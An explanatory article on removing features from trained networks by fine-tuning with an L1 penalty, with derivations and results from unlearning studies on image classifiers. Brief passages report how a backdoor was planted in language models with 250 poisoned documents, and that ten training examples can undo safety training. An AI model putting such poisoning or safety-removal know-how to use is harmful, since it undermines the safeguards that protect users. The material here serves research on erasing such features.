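# Removing unwanted features from neural networks by fine-tuning with an L1 penalty

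## What it means to remove a feature from a trained network

Machine unlearning means changing a trained neural network so that it loses something it learned, without retraining it from scratch. Interest in it grew out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have companies delete their personal data, and researchers asked how a company could do this once a model had learned from the data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) describe in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* how the aims later widened to include copyright and safety. One family of methods fine-tunes the network with an L1 penalty, an extra term in the training objective that drives many of the values it penalises to exactly zero. Most of the direct evidence on these methods comes from small image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories.

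### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) compares them to knobs, and the language model GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. The weights are unlabelled, and what the network has learned about ships, or about one person, is usually spread over many weights that also serve other purposes. This is why Bogen and colleagues insist that deleting information from a model is nothing like deleting an entry from a database.

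Training sets the weights. The developer runs examples through the network and computes a loss, a single number that grows as the answers get worse. For $N$ examples with inputs $x_i$ and correct answers $y_i$, and a network $f$ with weights $w$, the loss is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i; w),\, y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on one example. The training procedure works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower $L$, moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Fine-tuning is the same procedure started from weights that an earlier training run produced, normally for a much shorter time. Plain fine-tuning, in the setting of unlearning, means further training on the data worth keeping, with nothing added to the loss.

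### What may count as an unwanted feature

A feature, in the broad sense, is anything specific that a network has learned and can use. The simplest case is a class. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, can recognise ships, and a developer may want to remove that ability.

A memorised text is another. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and got back almost the whole book, nearly word for word. (Most of the models they tested had not memorised most of the books.)

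Skills, such as finding security holes in software, are harder to isolate because no single document teaches them. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model may rebuild such a dangerous capability by recombining harmless knowledge it retains.

A backdoor is a hidden response that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted one in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights by including 250 doctored documents in the training text. The models produced gibberish after the trigger phrase and behaved normally without it. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

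### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained model

An unlearning method needs examples that show which feature to remove, called the forget set. The retain set is the data on which performance should stay the same, and in most experiments it is the rest of the original training data. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, distinguish class-wise forgetting, where the forget set holds every training example of one class, from random data forgetting, where it holds a random sample from all classes. This approach works well for removing classes, memorised texts and backdoors whose poisoned examples the developer can find. It works poorly for skills, because a skill may depend on thousands of individually harmless documents.

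The usual standard of comparison is the retrained model, a new network trained from scratch on the retain set alone. It serves as the standard because data left out of its training cannot have influenced its weights.

Retraining is slow and expensive. On ResNet-18, a small image network, Jia and colleagues report that plain fine-tuning takes 0.06 times as long as retraining. Retraining the largest systems costs far more, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. Retraining also discards the whole earlier run, and the next deletion request requires doing it again. A developer could handle requests in batches, as Bogen and colleagues observe, but might still have to retrain many times. Researchers who want a retrained model for comparison therefore tend to use networks small enough to train repeatedly, which is one reason the evidence is concentrated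 on small networks.

Comparison with a retrained model is an imperfect standard. Bogen and colleagues give the example of an image generator retrained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman that its developer could identify. Photographs of people in Halloween costumes may remain in the data, and the new model may still draw something very like the character. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) treats the retrained model as a reference rather than an oracle, because it depends on one training recipe and other valid solutions may exist. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues review theoretical objections in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023). Training on two datasets with no example in common can lead to nearly the same weights, so one cannot prove from the weights alone that a network has forgotten anything. Changing the training settings also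 yields a different retrained model, so a network that doesn't match one particular retrained model has not necessarily failed to forget. The comparison is still useful, but a small gap to a single retrained model deserves little attention.

### How researchers score the result

Three of the common measures are accuracies, or shares of correct answers. Forget accuracy is measured on the forget set, retain accuracy on the retain set, and test accuracy on new examples from neither set. When the forget set is a whole class, Jia and colleagues also exclude that class from the test set, since a network that has forgotten the class should misclassify its examples.

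Membership inference is an attack that tries to tell from a model whether given data were part of its training. It exploits the fact that networks tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. Strong versions train many extra models, with and without the example in question, to measure how it affects the outputs. Simpler versions need less computation and use basic statistics of the model's outputs. Dine, Furon and Faure (2025), in *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients*, defend using the simpler versions to compare unlearning methods, arguing that they generally rank the methods in the same order as the strong versions. However, *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) cautions that a score averaged over all decision thresholds can hide a handful of examples that the attack identifies with confidence.

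Running time is the least controversial measure. *Learning with Unlearning* measures it as the clock time needed to turn the trained network into the edited one, excluding the original training and the final evaluation.

"Unlearning accuracy" means error on the forget set in some papers and accuracy on it in others, and membership inference scores vary in the same way. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, use the opposite convention to Jia and colleagues. So do Dine and colleagues, even though they cite Jia and colleagues for their metrics.

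| Paper | "Unlearning accuracy" | Membership inference score |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Share of the forget set the model gets wrong | Share of the forget set the attack takes for data outside the training set |
| Dine and colleagues | Share of the forget set the model gets right | Share of the forget set the attack takes for training data |
| Liang and Li | Share of the forget set the model gets right | Accuracy of the attack, with 50% (chance) as the target |

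If a model classifies 94% of the forget set correctly, its unlearning accuracy is 6% by the formula of Jia and colleagues and 94% by that of Liang and Li. *OFMU* (2025) defines the term as accuracy on the forget set, where lower is better, but then says that the figure reported in practice is one minus that accuracy.

Whichever way a paper counts, a good score is one close to the retrained model's, not the highest or lowest possible. Jia and colleagues state this explicitly for all their measures. In random data forgetting, for example, a network retrained without some of the ship photographs still learns from the others what ships look like, and it will classify most of the missing ones correctly. If an edited network gets only 40% of them right, it has lost knowledge it should have kept. Kurmanji and colleagues add that conspicuously poor performance on an example can reveal that someone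 removed it. When a whole class is removed, the retrained model's accuracy on that class is very low. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that image classifiers trained without certain classes scored 0% on those classes and between 66% and 95% on the rest.

Kurmanji and colleagues argue that the right target depends on the purpose. When the forget set carries harmful biases, they say, the model should never give the unwanted answer, even if a model retrained without that data would. For a backdoor, the two standards should require nearly the same behavior, because a network that never saw the poisoned examples has no learned response to the trigger.

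### Erasure and suppression

Accuracy tests and the membership attacks that need less compute use only a network's outputs. A network may therefore pass them either because it no longer holds the feature (erasure) or because it still holds the feature but does not show it in its outputs (suppression). *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses the term "output forgetting" for a network whose outputs match the retrained model's on both the forget set and the retain set. It treats as a separate question whether the activations, the intermediate numbers computed between input and output, also match.

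Suppressing a feature can take only a small change to the network. Many networks pass their intermediate values through a function called a ReLU, which returns zero for any negative input. Fine-tuning can suppress a response by lowering the bias, a constant added to the value, until the value falls below zero, while barely changing the weights that compute it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examines this in a small artificial network. The network could still compute a useful score for the supposedly removed target before the ReLU, and restoring the old bias partly exposed it.

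In 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued that developers should expect fine-tuning to hide a large language model's capabilities rather than erase them. The fine-tuning loss depends only on the model's outputs, so it doesn't favour erasing a capability over hiding it. Casper cited experiments in which as few as ten training examples undid a model's safety training, and studies of models' internal mechanisms suggesting that fine-tuning leaves earlier abilities largely intact. If a dangerous ability remains, a cleverly worded prompt or a little more training may bring it out, perhaps in a way that nobody thought to test. Casper called for "deep" forgetting, through selected training data or methods that act on a model's internals. He counted weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, as a simple example, and an L1 penalty on the weights is closely related to it.

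It is less clear how far the argument applies to small networks, because it relied on evidence that large pretrained models resist forgetting. Jia and colleagues instead explain the effect of plain fine-tuning on image classifiers by catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose older learning as it trains on other data. The results of Souly and colleagues fall somewhere in between. When they continued training a language model of 6.9 billion weights on clean text, a backdoor that switched its language from English to German weakened, but slowly.

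Researchers use three kinds of test to distinguish erasure from suppression. In membership inference, they try to determine from the edited model whether its training data included the forget set. In a relearning test, they briefly retrain the edited model and check whether the feature returns faster than a network would learn it from scratch. In probing, they train a simple classifier, usually a linear one, on the model's activations to see whether it can still detect the feature.

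For years nobody had checked tests for removed knowledge against models whose inner state was known. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, did so with two small language models and the birthplaces of invented people. Some copies never learned the birthplaces, while others learned them and then stopped giving them after training that changed only the upper layers, so the facts certainly remained in the frozen layers below. Kaleem scored each test by how well it separated the two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' answers scored only 0.51 to 0.58, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for linear probes on the last layer and 0.65 to 0.80 for relearning. The probes and relearning disagreed about models that had undergone ordinary unlearning methods. Probes found no more trace of the birthplaces than in a model that had never learned them, but a little retraining brought them back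 much faster than such a model could learn them. A linear probe can therefore miss information that a network still holds.

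## How an L1 penalty sets numbers to exactly zero

Plain fine-tuning moves a weight only if the loss on the retain set depends on it, so a weight that mattered only for the forget set keeps its value from the original training. An L1 penalty pulls every weight toward zero, including those that don't affect this loss. The pull stays equally strong as a weight shrinks, so the weight can reach zero and stay there.

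### Three measures of size

Suppose a network has only three weights, 3, 0 and −4. Their L0 norm, $\|w\|_0$, is the number of nonzero weights, here 2. Their L1 norm, $\|w\|_1$, is the sum of the absolute values, here 7. Their L2 norm, $\|w\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of squares, here 5. An L2 penalty normally uses the square of this norm.

The L0 norm, the number of non-zero weights, measures sparsity directly. Raff and Holt (2026), in *Simpler Methods Work Better for L1 Penalized Logistic Models and Large Datasets*, complain that researchers who test L1 methods rarely report it. Many had tested penalties so strong that only about 100 input features out of millions kept a non-zero weight, and reporting the L0 norm would have revealed this.

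As a penalty, though, L0 is awkward. The count stays the same when a weight falls from 0.3 to 0.2, so it gives gradient training no direction to follow, and trying every possible set of non-zero weights means $2^n$ trials for $n$ weights. The L1 norm is the usual substitute. It has a definite slope everywhere except at zero, and if the original loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl), adding an L1 penalty keeps it convex. Statisticians call a linear model with this penalty the lasso. For a network with retain loss $L_r$, the training objective becomes

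$$L_r(w) + \gamma \|w\|_1,$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty.

### The calculation for one weight

Hold all the weights fixed except one, and approximate the retain loss by a parabola, $\frac{h}{2}(w-a)^2$. Here $a$ is the value that plain fine-tuning would reach, and the curvature $h$ measures how sharply the loss rises as $w$ moves away from $a$. A large $h$ means that the retain set needs this weight close to $a$. If $h=0$, the retain loss does not depend on the weight at all, plain fine-tuning leaves it alone, and $a$ is simply its starting value. With the penalty, the quantity to minimise is

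$$J(w) = \frac{h}{2}(w-a)^2 + \gamma|w|.$$

Take $a$ and $h$ to be positive. For $w>0$ the slope of $J$ is $h(w-a)+\gamma$, which equals zero at $w = a-\gamma/h$. If that value is positive, it is the minimum. If $\gamma/h$ is at least as large as $a$, the slope is positive for every $w>0$, so $J$ keeps falling as $w$ decreases to zero. For $w<0$ the slope is $h(w-a)-\gamma$, which is negative, so $J$ starts to rise again as soon as $w$ passes zero. The minimum is then exactly at zero. A negative $a$ gives the mirror image, and one formula covers both cases:

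$$w^* = \operatorname{sign}(a)\,\max\!\left(|a|-\frac{\gamma}{h},\,0\right).$$

This operation, called soft-thresholding, moves $a$ towards zero by $\gamma/h$ and stops at zero if $a$ would cross it. A lecture in the course Introduction to Machine Learning derives the same formula for many weights at once by assuming that they do not interact in the loss, which the lecturers admit is a cheat. The weights of a real network interact a great deal, so the formula is only a rough guide to how any one weight changes.

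The formula also shows that a weight goes to zero when $h|a| \le \gamma$. Since $h|a|$ is the steepness of the retain loss at $w=0$, this happens when the loss is no steeper than $\gamma$ there. The loss need not be a parabola. Fleuret, in *L2 and L1 penalties*, uses the curve $(x-1)^2+\frac{1}{6}(x-1)^3$, which has its minimum at 1 and a slope of −3/2 at zero. An L1 penalty of strength 1 moves the minimum to about 0.41, and any strength from 3/2 upwards moves it to zero. Fleuret states the rule for convex losses. A neural network's loss is not convex, so a gradient smaller than $\gamma$ at zero only makes zero a local minimum, and there may be a lower one elsewhere.

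An L2 penalty of the same strength, $\frac{\gamma}{2}w^2$, gives

$$w^* = \frac{h}{h+\gamma}\,a.$$

An L2 penalty scales the weight down by a fixed proportion, so the result is zero only if $a$ or $h$ was already zero. The penalty's slope is $\gamma w$, which shrinks with the weight and reaches zero when the weight does. On Fleuret's curve, even a penalty of $4x^2$ leaves the minimum at about $x = 0.17$.

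### A worked example

The table shows each penalty applied at strength 0.1 to three example weights. Performance on the retain set depends on weight A, barely depends on weight B and does not depend on weight C. The L0 penalty adds 0.1 to the loss for each nonzero weight, regardless of its size.

| Weight | $a$ | $h$ | Plain fine-tuning | L1 | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (needed) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.82 | 2 |
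| B (barely needed) | 1.5 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C (not used) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For A, the L1 threshold $\gamma/h$ is 0.1, so the weight falls from 2 to 1.9. For B, the threshold is 0.1/0.05 = 2, which is more than the weight's value of 1.5, so the weight goes to zero. The loss without the penalty doesn't depend on C, so a penalty of any strength sets C to zero.

C is the weight that matters most for unlearning. If it served only the forget set, plain fine-tuning leaves it at 1.5. Both the L1 and L2 penalties have their minimum at zero for this weight, but only L1 brings it exactly there. With a step size and penalty strength of 0.1, each L1 step subtracts 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so C reaches zero after 150 steps. An L2 step multiplies the weight by one minus the step size times the strength, as the textbook chapter *Weight Decay* shows. That factor is 0.99 here, so C is 0.33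 after 150 steps and about 0.00006 after 1,000, and it never reaches exactly zero. An L1 run also has to be long enough, since stopping after 100 steps would leave C at 0.5.

Setting B to zero raises the retain loss by $\frac{0.05}{2}\times 1.5^2 \approx 0.056$ but lowers the penalty by 0.15, so the total falls even though the network gets slightly worse on data it should handle well. The penalty also shrinks A, which matters for the retain set, and this adds 0.005 to the retain loss.

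An L0 penalty avoids the shrinkage. It keeps a weight at its full value if removing it would raise the loss by more than $\gamma$, and otherwise sets it to zero. This rule is called hard thresholding. *Subgradient Methods for Nonsmooth Sample Average Approximation* (2026) uses L1 in the first two phases of a three-phase optimisation method and L0 in the last, so that the surviving numbers are no longer shrunk.

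### The proximal gradient step

No formula gives the minimum for a whole network, so training has to approach it in steps. The proximal gradient method splits each step in two. With step size $\eta$ and gradient $g_k$ of the retain loss alone, it computes

$$w' = w_k - \eta g_k, \qquad w_{k+1} = \operatorname{sign}(w')\,\max(|w'|-\eta\gamma,\,0),$$

separately for every weight. The first half is an ordinary training step without the penalty, and the second is soft-thresholding by $\eta\gamma$. In code this takes one extra line, as the textbook chapter *Overfitting* shows for logistic regression.

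The threshold $\eta\gamma$ follows from the calculation for one weight. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) explains that each step minimises a simplified objective. A straight line replaces the retain loss, an extra term $\frac{1}{2\eta}(w-w_k)^2$ keeps the new weight near the old one, and the penalty stays unchanged. The line and the extra term add up to a parabola with its lowest point at $w'$ and curvature $1/\eta$. Substituting $a=w'$ and $h=1/\eta$ into the soft-thresholding formula gives a threshold of $\gamma/h=\eta\gamma$. The gradient can come from a small random batch of examples, as it does in nearly all network training.

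Suppose a weight is 0.004, and $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.1, so the threshold is 0.01. A gradient of 0.02 moves the weight to 0.002, and soft-thresholding then sets it to zero. If the next gradient is −0.05, the weight moves to 0.005 and thresholding returns it to zero. Only a gradient larger than $\gamma$ in size can make the weight nonzero again. A gradient of −0.3, for example, moves it to 0.03, and thresholding leaves 0.02. If a developer lowers $\gamma$ towards zero late in a run, the threshold falls too, and small gradients can then move the weight away from zero.

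Fleuret tried the method on LeNet, a small image network, training it from scratch on 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits. Without a penalty, its test error was 6.4%. A weak penalty set 10.6% of the weights to exactly zero, and the error was 6.8%. A stronger one zeroed 61.9% of the weights and raised the error to 10.1%, and the strongest zeroed more than 90% and raised it to 51.6%. In this small network, the method produced exact zeros, but too strong a penalty also damaged abilities the network should keep.

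*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* proves that if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, proximal steps converge as fast with the penalty as ordinary gradient steps do without it. Kumar (2024) objects in *GD doesn't make the cut* that networks with ReLUs do not have smooth losses. Soft-thresholding still gives exact zeros in such networks, but no theorem guarantees that the resulting network is the best one for that penalty strength.

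### Why ordinary training leaves small values behind

The easiest way to use an L1 penalty is to add it to the loss and let the software differentiate the sum, but this doesn't give exact zeros. *Non-linear, Sparse Dimensionality Reduction via Path Lasso Penalized Autoencoders* (2021) traces the problem to the corner in $|w|$ at zero, where any slope between −1 and 1 is valid. A weight can stay at zero because one of those slopes balances the gradient of the loss. Standard software instead uses a slope of +1 for positive weights, −1 for negative ones and 0 at zero itself.

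A weight close to zero then overshoots it. Kumar works through the simplest case, in which the penalty is the whole loss. Two weights start at 0.5053, and with a step size of 0.01 and a strength of 1, every step moves them by 0.01. After 50 steps they reach 0.0053, and from then on they alternate between −0.0047 and 0.0053. Kumar proves that weights with random starting values will, with probability 1, never be exactly zero, and that each ends up closer to zero than the step size times the strength. Raising the strength can therefore leave weights farther from zero. At strength 100, the same weights alternate between 0.5053 and −0.4947.

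Even a weight that lands on zero will not stay there, because the software sets the penalty's slope to 0 at that point and the slightest loss gradient then moves the weight away. Raff and Holt, who work with linear models, correct this with a separate rule for weights at zero. They subtract $\gamma$ from the size of the loss gradient and move the weight only if the result is positive.

Kumar also fine-tuned VGG16, a larger image network, on CIFAR-10 with a step size of 0.003. At strength 2, fewer than 0.2% of the weights ended within 0.00001 of zero. At a strength of 0.002 or less (the paper gives two values), more than 90% did. Most of this difference comes from how far the penalty moves a weight at each step. That distance, the step size times the strength, is 0.006 for the strong penalty and at most 0.000006 for the weak one, so only the weak penalty could hold weights within 0.00001 of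 zero. Kumar instead takes the result as a reason to doubt L1 penalties as a way of pruning networks.

Unlearning experiments use weak penalties. Jia and colleagues use a strength of around 0.0005 in their method, l1-sparse unlearning. With a step size of 0.01, which they use for plain fine-tuning, a weight that doesn't affect the loss on the retain set would end within 0.000005 of zero. Random variation between batches leaves weights that slightly affect this loss farther from zero.

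A penalty strength $\gamma$ that works with one optimiser is also a poor guide to the strength needed with another. RMSProp, a popular variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. When the penalty is the only source of gradient, this division cancels $\gamma$, and Kumar shows that the weights follow the same path at any strength.

The usual remedy is hard thresholding, which sets every weight whose magnitude is below a small cut-off to zero after training. *Stochastic Training of Neural Networks via Successive Convex Approximations* (2017) describes this step as necessary whenever researchers train L1-penalised networks in the standard way. *Compressed Learning of Deep Neural Networks for OpenCL-Capable Embedded Systems* (2019) instead uses proximal steps, which produce zeros during training. Without either method, a network may have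 thousands of negligible weights and still count as fully dense. Jia and colleagues applied no hard threshold in their backdoor experiment, so they plot the l1-sparse network at 0% sparsity.

### Penalising the change instead of the weight

An L1 penalty can also hold weights at their original values. Let $w_0$ be the weights before fine-tuning, and let $d=w-w_0$ be the change. If we replace the weight penalty $\gamma\|w\|_1$ with a change penalty, $\gamma\|w-w_0\|_1=\gamma\|d\|_1$, everything said so far about $w$ applies to $d$, where a zero means that a weight has not changed.

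Suppose that fine-tuning without a penalty would change four weights by −1.5, −0.3, −0.1 and 0.05, and that each has a curvature of 1. At strength 0.2 the two kinds of penalty give:

| Change without a penalty | −1.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an L1 change penalty | −1.3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| With an L2 change penalty | −1.25 | −0.25 | −0.08 | 0.04 |

L1 shrinks each change by 0.2 and sets any change smaller than 0.2 to exactly zero, while L2 divides all four changes by 1.2, so none of them becomes zero. The weights don't have to be close to zero. A weight that started at 2 and changed by −1.3 ends at 0.7, and the network has as many nonzero weights as before.

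To penalize changes from the original weights $w_0$, the proximal step soft-thresholds $w'-w_0$ instead of $w'$ after the ordinary gradient step, then adds the result back to $w_0$. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu et al., 2023) derives this step for a variant of its unlearning method. Thresholding matters because training on the change penalty with ordinary gradient steps alone leaves nearly every weight slightly different from its original value.

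Researchers had already used change penalties for the opposite purpose, to help a network keep what it knows. In *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) fine-tuned image networks for new tasks while trying to preserve useful knowledge from their first training. They argued that an ordinary penalty pulls the weights towards zero, and so away from the values that hold that knowledge. They tested L1 and L2 change penalties, and a group lasso version that freezes whole sets of weights together, and recommended L2 as the default.

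The effect on unlearning depends on whether the L1 penalty applies to the weights themselves or to their changes from their starting values. Suppose the weights A, B and C start at 2, 1.5 and 1.5, where the retain loss is at its minimum. The weight penalty moves them to 1.9, 0 and 0, so it produces two zeros but changes all three weights. A change penalty with the same retain loss leaves all three where they started, because any change would increase the penalty without lowering the retain loss. C therefore stays at 1.5 and still contributes whatever it did to the unwanted feature.

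A weight penalty may therefore change every weight in the network, so it does not produce a localised edit, even if it sets many weights to zero. It can still cause forgetting without using the forget set, by setting to zero weights that the retain set does not need. However, it also removes unused weights unrelated to the feature, and it largely preserves weights that the feature shares with the retain set. A change penalty can confine an edit to a few weights, but it does not cause forgetting by itself. That requires another part of the loss, such as a term that trains the network to give wrong answers on the forget set.

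## Penalising the weights while training on the data to keep

L1-sparse unlearning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds an L1 penalty on the weights to ordinary fine-tuning. In their tests on removing a class, fine-tuning without the penalty forgot the least of the methods they tried.

### Why plain fine-tuning forgets so little

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, explain the failure with linear regression, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Their model has more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit every example exactly. Original training picks the setting with the smallest L2 norm, and retraining does the same on the retain set alone. Fine-tuning picks, among the settings that fit the retain set, the one closest to the original weights $w_0$:

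$$w_{\text{fine-tuned}} = \arg\min_w \|w-w_0\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad X_r^\top w = y_r,$$

where $X_r$ holds the retained inputs and $y_r$ their correct answers. But $w_0$ already fits the retain set. The closest setting is therefore $w_0$ itself, and fine-tuning changes nothing.

Suppose a linear model has three weights. The retain set is one example with inputs (1, 0, 0) and target 2, and the forget set is one example with inputs (0, 1, 0) and target 3. Training on both examples gives the weights (2, 3, 0). Retraining without the second gives (2, 0, 0), so the model outputs 0 for the forgotten example. Fine-tuning the original model on the retained example alone leaves the weights at (2, 3, 0), because the error is already zero and so is the gradient. The model still outputs 3 for the forgotten example. With squared error as the loss and an L1 penalty of strength 0.1, the minimum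 is at (1.95, 0, 0), very close to the retrained weights.

The result is the same when the two sets share inputs. Suppose the forget example has inputs (1, 1, 0) and answer 5. The original weights are again (2, 3, 0), and fine-tuning again does not change them. Ding and colleagues prove this for both cases. They also prove that if the sets share no inputs, deleting the weights that serve only the forget set, before fine-tuning starts, gives the same losses as retraining. If the sets share inputs, the developer should keep the shared weights, because deleting them raises the loss on the retain set. A weight penalty has roughly the same effect without the developer having to select which weights to delete.

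In a real classifier, the retain loss never falls to exactly zero, so fine-tuning does move the weights, and no weight belongs to a single input. The prediction still held when Ding and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The fine-tuned network misclassified 0.18% of the forget set when it was a random sample, compared with 5.80% for a retrained model, and 8.36% when it was a whole class, compared with 100%. Their remedy finds the weights that matter little for the retain set and changes only those. For random forgetting on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average gap between the unlearned and retrained models from 4.48 points to 0.88, but the method also trains on the forget set with deliberately wrong labels, which l1-sparse unlearning doesn't require.

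### The method step by step

The developer starts with the original weights, the retain set and a penalty strength $\gamma$, and does not train on the forget set. At each step, the training program draws a batch of retained images, computes the ordinary classification loss, adds the penalty $\gamma_t\|w\|_1$ and updates every weight. The factor $\gamma_t$ is the penalty strength in epoch $t$ (one epoch is one pass over the retain set).

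The method's code repository, *Unlearn Sparse*, includes a command that appears to run the method for ten epochs with a step size of 0.01.

Jia and colleagues searched for $\gamma$ between 0.00001 and 0.1, weighing test accuracy against forgetting, and settled on about 0.0005. They found the results sensitive to this choice and tried three schedules over the $T$ epochs of a run:

- constant: $\gamma_t = \gamma$
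- growing: $\gamma_t = \frac{2t}{T}\gamma$
- decaying: $\gamma_t = \left(2-\frac{2t}{T}\right)\gamma$

With ten epochs and $\gamma = 0.0005$, the growing schedule rises from 0.0001 in the first epoch to 0.001 in the last, and the decaying schedule falls from 0.0009 to zero. The average strength is nearly the same in all three schedules, so they differ mainly in when the penalty acts.

These settings also limit which weights the penalty can clear. If only the penalty acts on a weight, each step moves it toward zero by the step size times the penalty strength, here 0.000005. With about 45,000 retained images in batches of 256, ten epochs take about 1,760 steps, so the weight moves about 0.009 in total. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, would increase this to about 0.09 if set to 0.9, the value Jia and colleagues list for their pruning runs. With or without momentum,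 the penalty by itself clears only weights that were small to begin with. A large weight used only for the forget set would survive, unlike in the linear example, where training runs until it reaches the minimum.

### Forgetting a random tenth of the images

Jia and colleagues tried to make ResNet-18 forget a random 10% of its CIFAR-10 training images. In the table, forget error is the percentage of these images that the network misclassifies, and the membership score is the percentage that their attack classifies as unseen. The average gap is the mean distance from the retrained model's results across the four percentages.

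| Method | Forget error | Membership score | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Average gap | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 5.41 | 13.12 | 100.00 | 94.42 | 0 | 42.15 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 6.83 | 14.97 | 96.61 | 90.13 | 2.74 | 2.33 |
| L1, constant | 6.60 | 14.64 | 96.51 | 87.30 | 3.33 | 2.53 |
| L1, growing | 3.80 | 8.75 | 97.13 | 90.63 | 3.16 | 2.53 |
| L1, decaying | 5.35 | 12.71 | 97.39 | 91.26 | 1.56 | 2.53 |

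The decaying schedule comes within 0.06 points of the retrained model's forget error in about a seventeenth of the retraining time, though its test accuracy is 3 points lower. Jia and colleagues conclude that it helps to promote sparsity early and then let the network recover its accuracy on the retain set. But the schedule improves only slightly on plain fine-tuning, with test accuracy 1.1 points higher and forget error 1.5 points lower. On average, the other two schedules end up farther from the retrained model than plain fine-tuning does. A developer who uses the method to avoid retraining has no retrained model to compare with, so would find it hard to choose a schedule or penalty strength.

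It is also odd that the penalty lowered the forget error. Plain fine-tuning already had a higher forget error than the retrained model, whereas in the runs of Ding and colleagues, on the same network and dataset, it forgot almost nothing. It also left retain accuracy at 99.92% in their runs but only 96.61% here. Jia and colleagues tuned the step size separately for each dataset, and the one they used here probably disturbed the whole network, increasing errors on all the data, including the forget set.

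Comparing errors on the forget set with errors on photographs the network has never seen separates forgetting from general damage. The retrained model has similar errors on both, 5.41% on the forget set and 5.58% on the test set. After l1-sparse unlearning with the decaying schedule, the errors are 5.35% and 8.74%. The network still does 3.4 points better on the photographs it was supposed to forget than on the test set, and plain fine-tuning leaves a similar advantage of 3.0 points. The forget error is therefore close to the retrained model's only because two faults cancel out. The network still benefits from having trained on the forget set, and it has become worse on photographs in general.

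The penalty had a much larger effect on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. It raised the forget error from 0.78% after plain fine-tuning to 20.77%, compared with 24.76% for the retrained model. Accuracy on forgotten images had exceeded accuracy on unseen ones by 24.1 points, and the penalty reduced this gap to 7.7 points, compared with 0.8 for the retrained model. Test accuracy was 71.52% with the penalty, 75.14% after plain fine-tuning and 74.46% after retraining. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the penalty raised the forget error from 2.28% to 4.06%, compared with 4.89% for the retrained model. Random forgetting thus gains least from the penalty on CIFAR-10, the dataset on which Jia and colleagues compare the schedules.

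The membership scores add little to this. The retrained model never saw the forget set, so a good attack would classify nearly all of those images as unseen, but this one does so for only 13%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* that a small change in the mix of training and test images used to build such an attack can move its score almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Later researchers tested l1-sparse unlearning with stronger attacks.

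### Forgetting a whole class

In their abstract, Jia and colleagues report a 77% gain in "unlearning efficacy" over plain fine-tuning. The figure comes from removing one CIFAR-10 class from ResNet-18. Plain fine-tuning gave a forget error of 22.53%, averaged over ten trials, and adding the penalty raised it to 100%, the same as retraining, so the gain is 77 percentage points. With the penalty, test accuracy on the other nine classes was 93.40% and the run took 2.53 minutes, compared with 94.83% and 43 minutes for retraining.

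They repeated the experiment on other networks and datasets. Retraining gives a forget error of 100% in every row.

| Dataset and network | Forget error, plain fine-tuning | Forget error, L1 penalty | Test accuracy, L1 penalty | Test accuracy, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 22.53 | 100.00 | 93.40 | 94.83 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20s | 83.10 | 98.57 | 90.18 | 92.22 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 49.76 | 96.46 | 92.83 | 94.18 |
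| CIFAR-10, Swin Transformer | 8.56 | 98.80 | 80.20 | 80.14 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 15.00 | 93.11 | 70.68 | 73.74 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 11.48 | 100.00 | 95.88 | 95.71 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 63.60 | 99.85 | 68.01 | 69.49 |

The penalty reaches at least 93% in every case, including on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where the run took 2.87 hours compared with 26 for retraining. The gain depends almost entirely on plain fine-tuning's score, which ranges from 8.56% to 83.10%. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 alone, Jia and colleagues measured 22.53% for plain fine-tuning, while Ding and colleagues measured 8.36%. The same penalty would have gained 92 points over the lower baseline.

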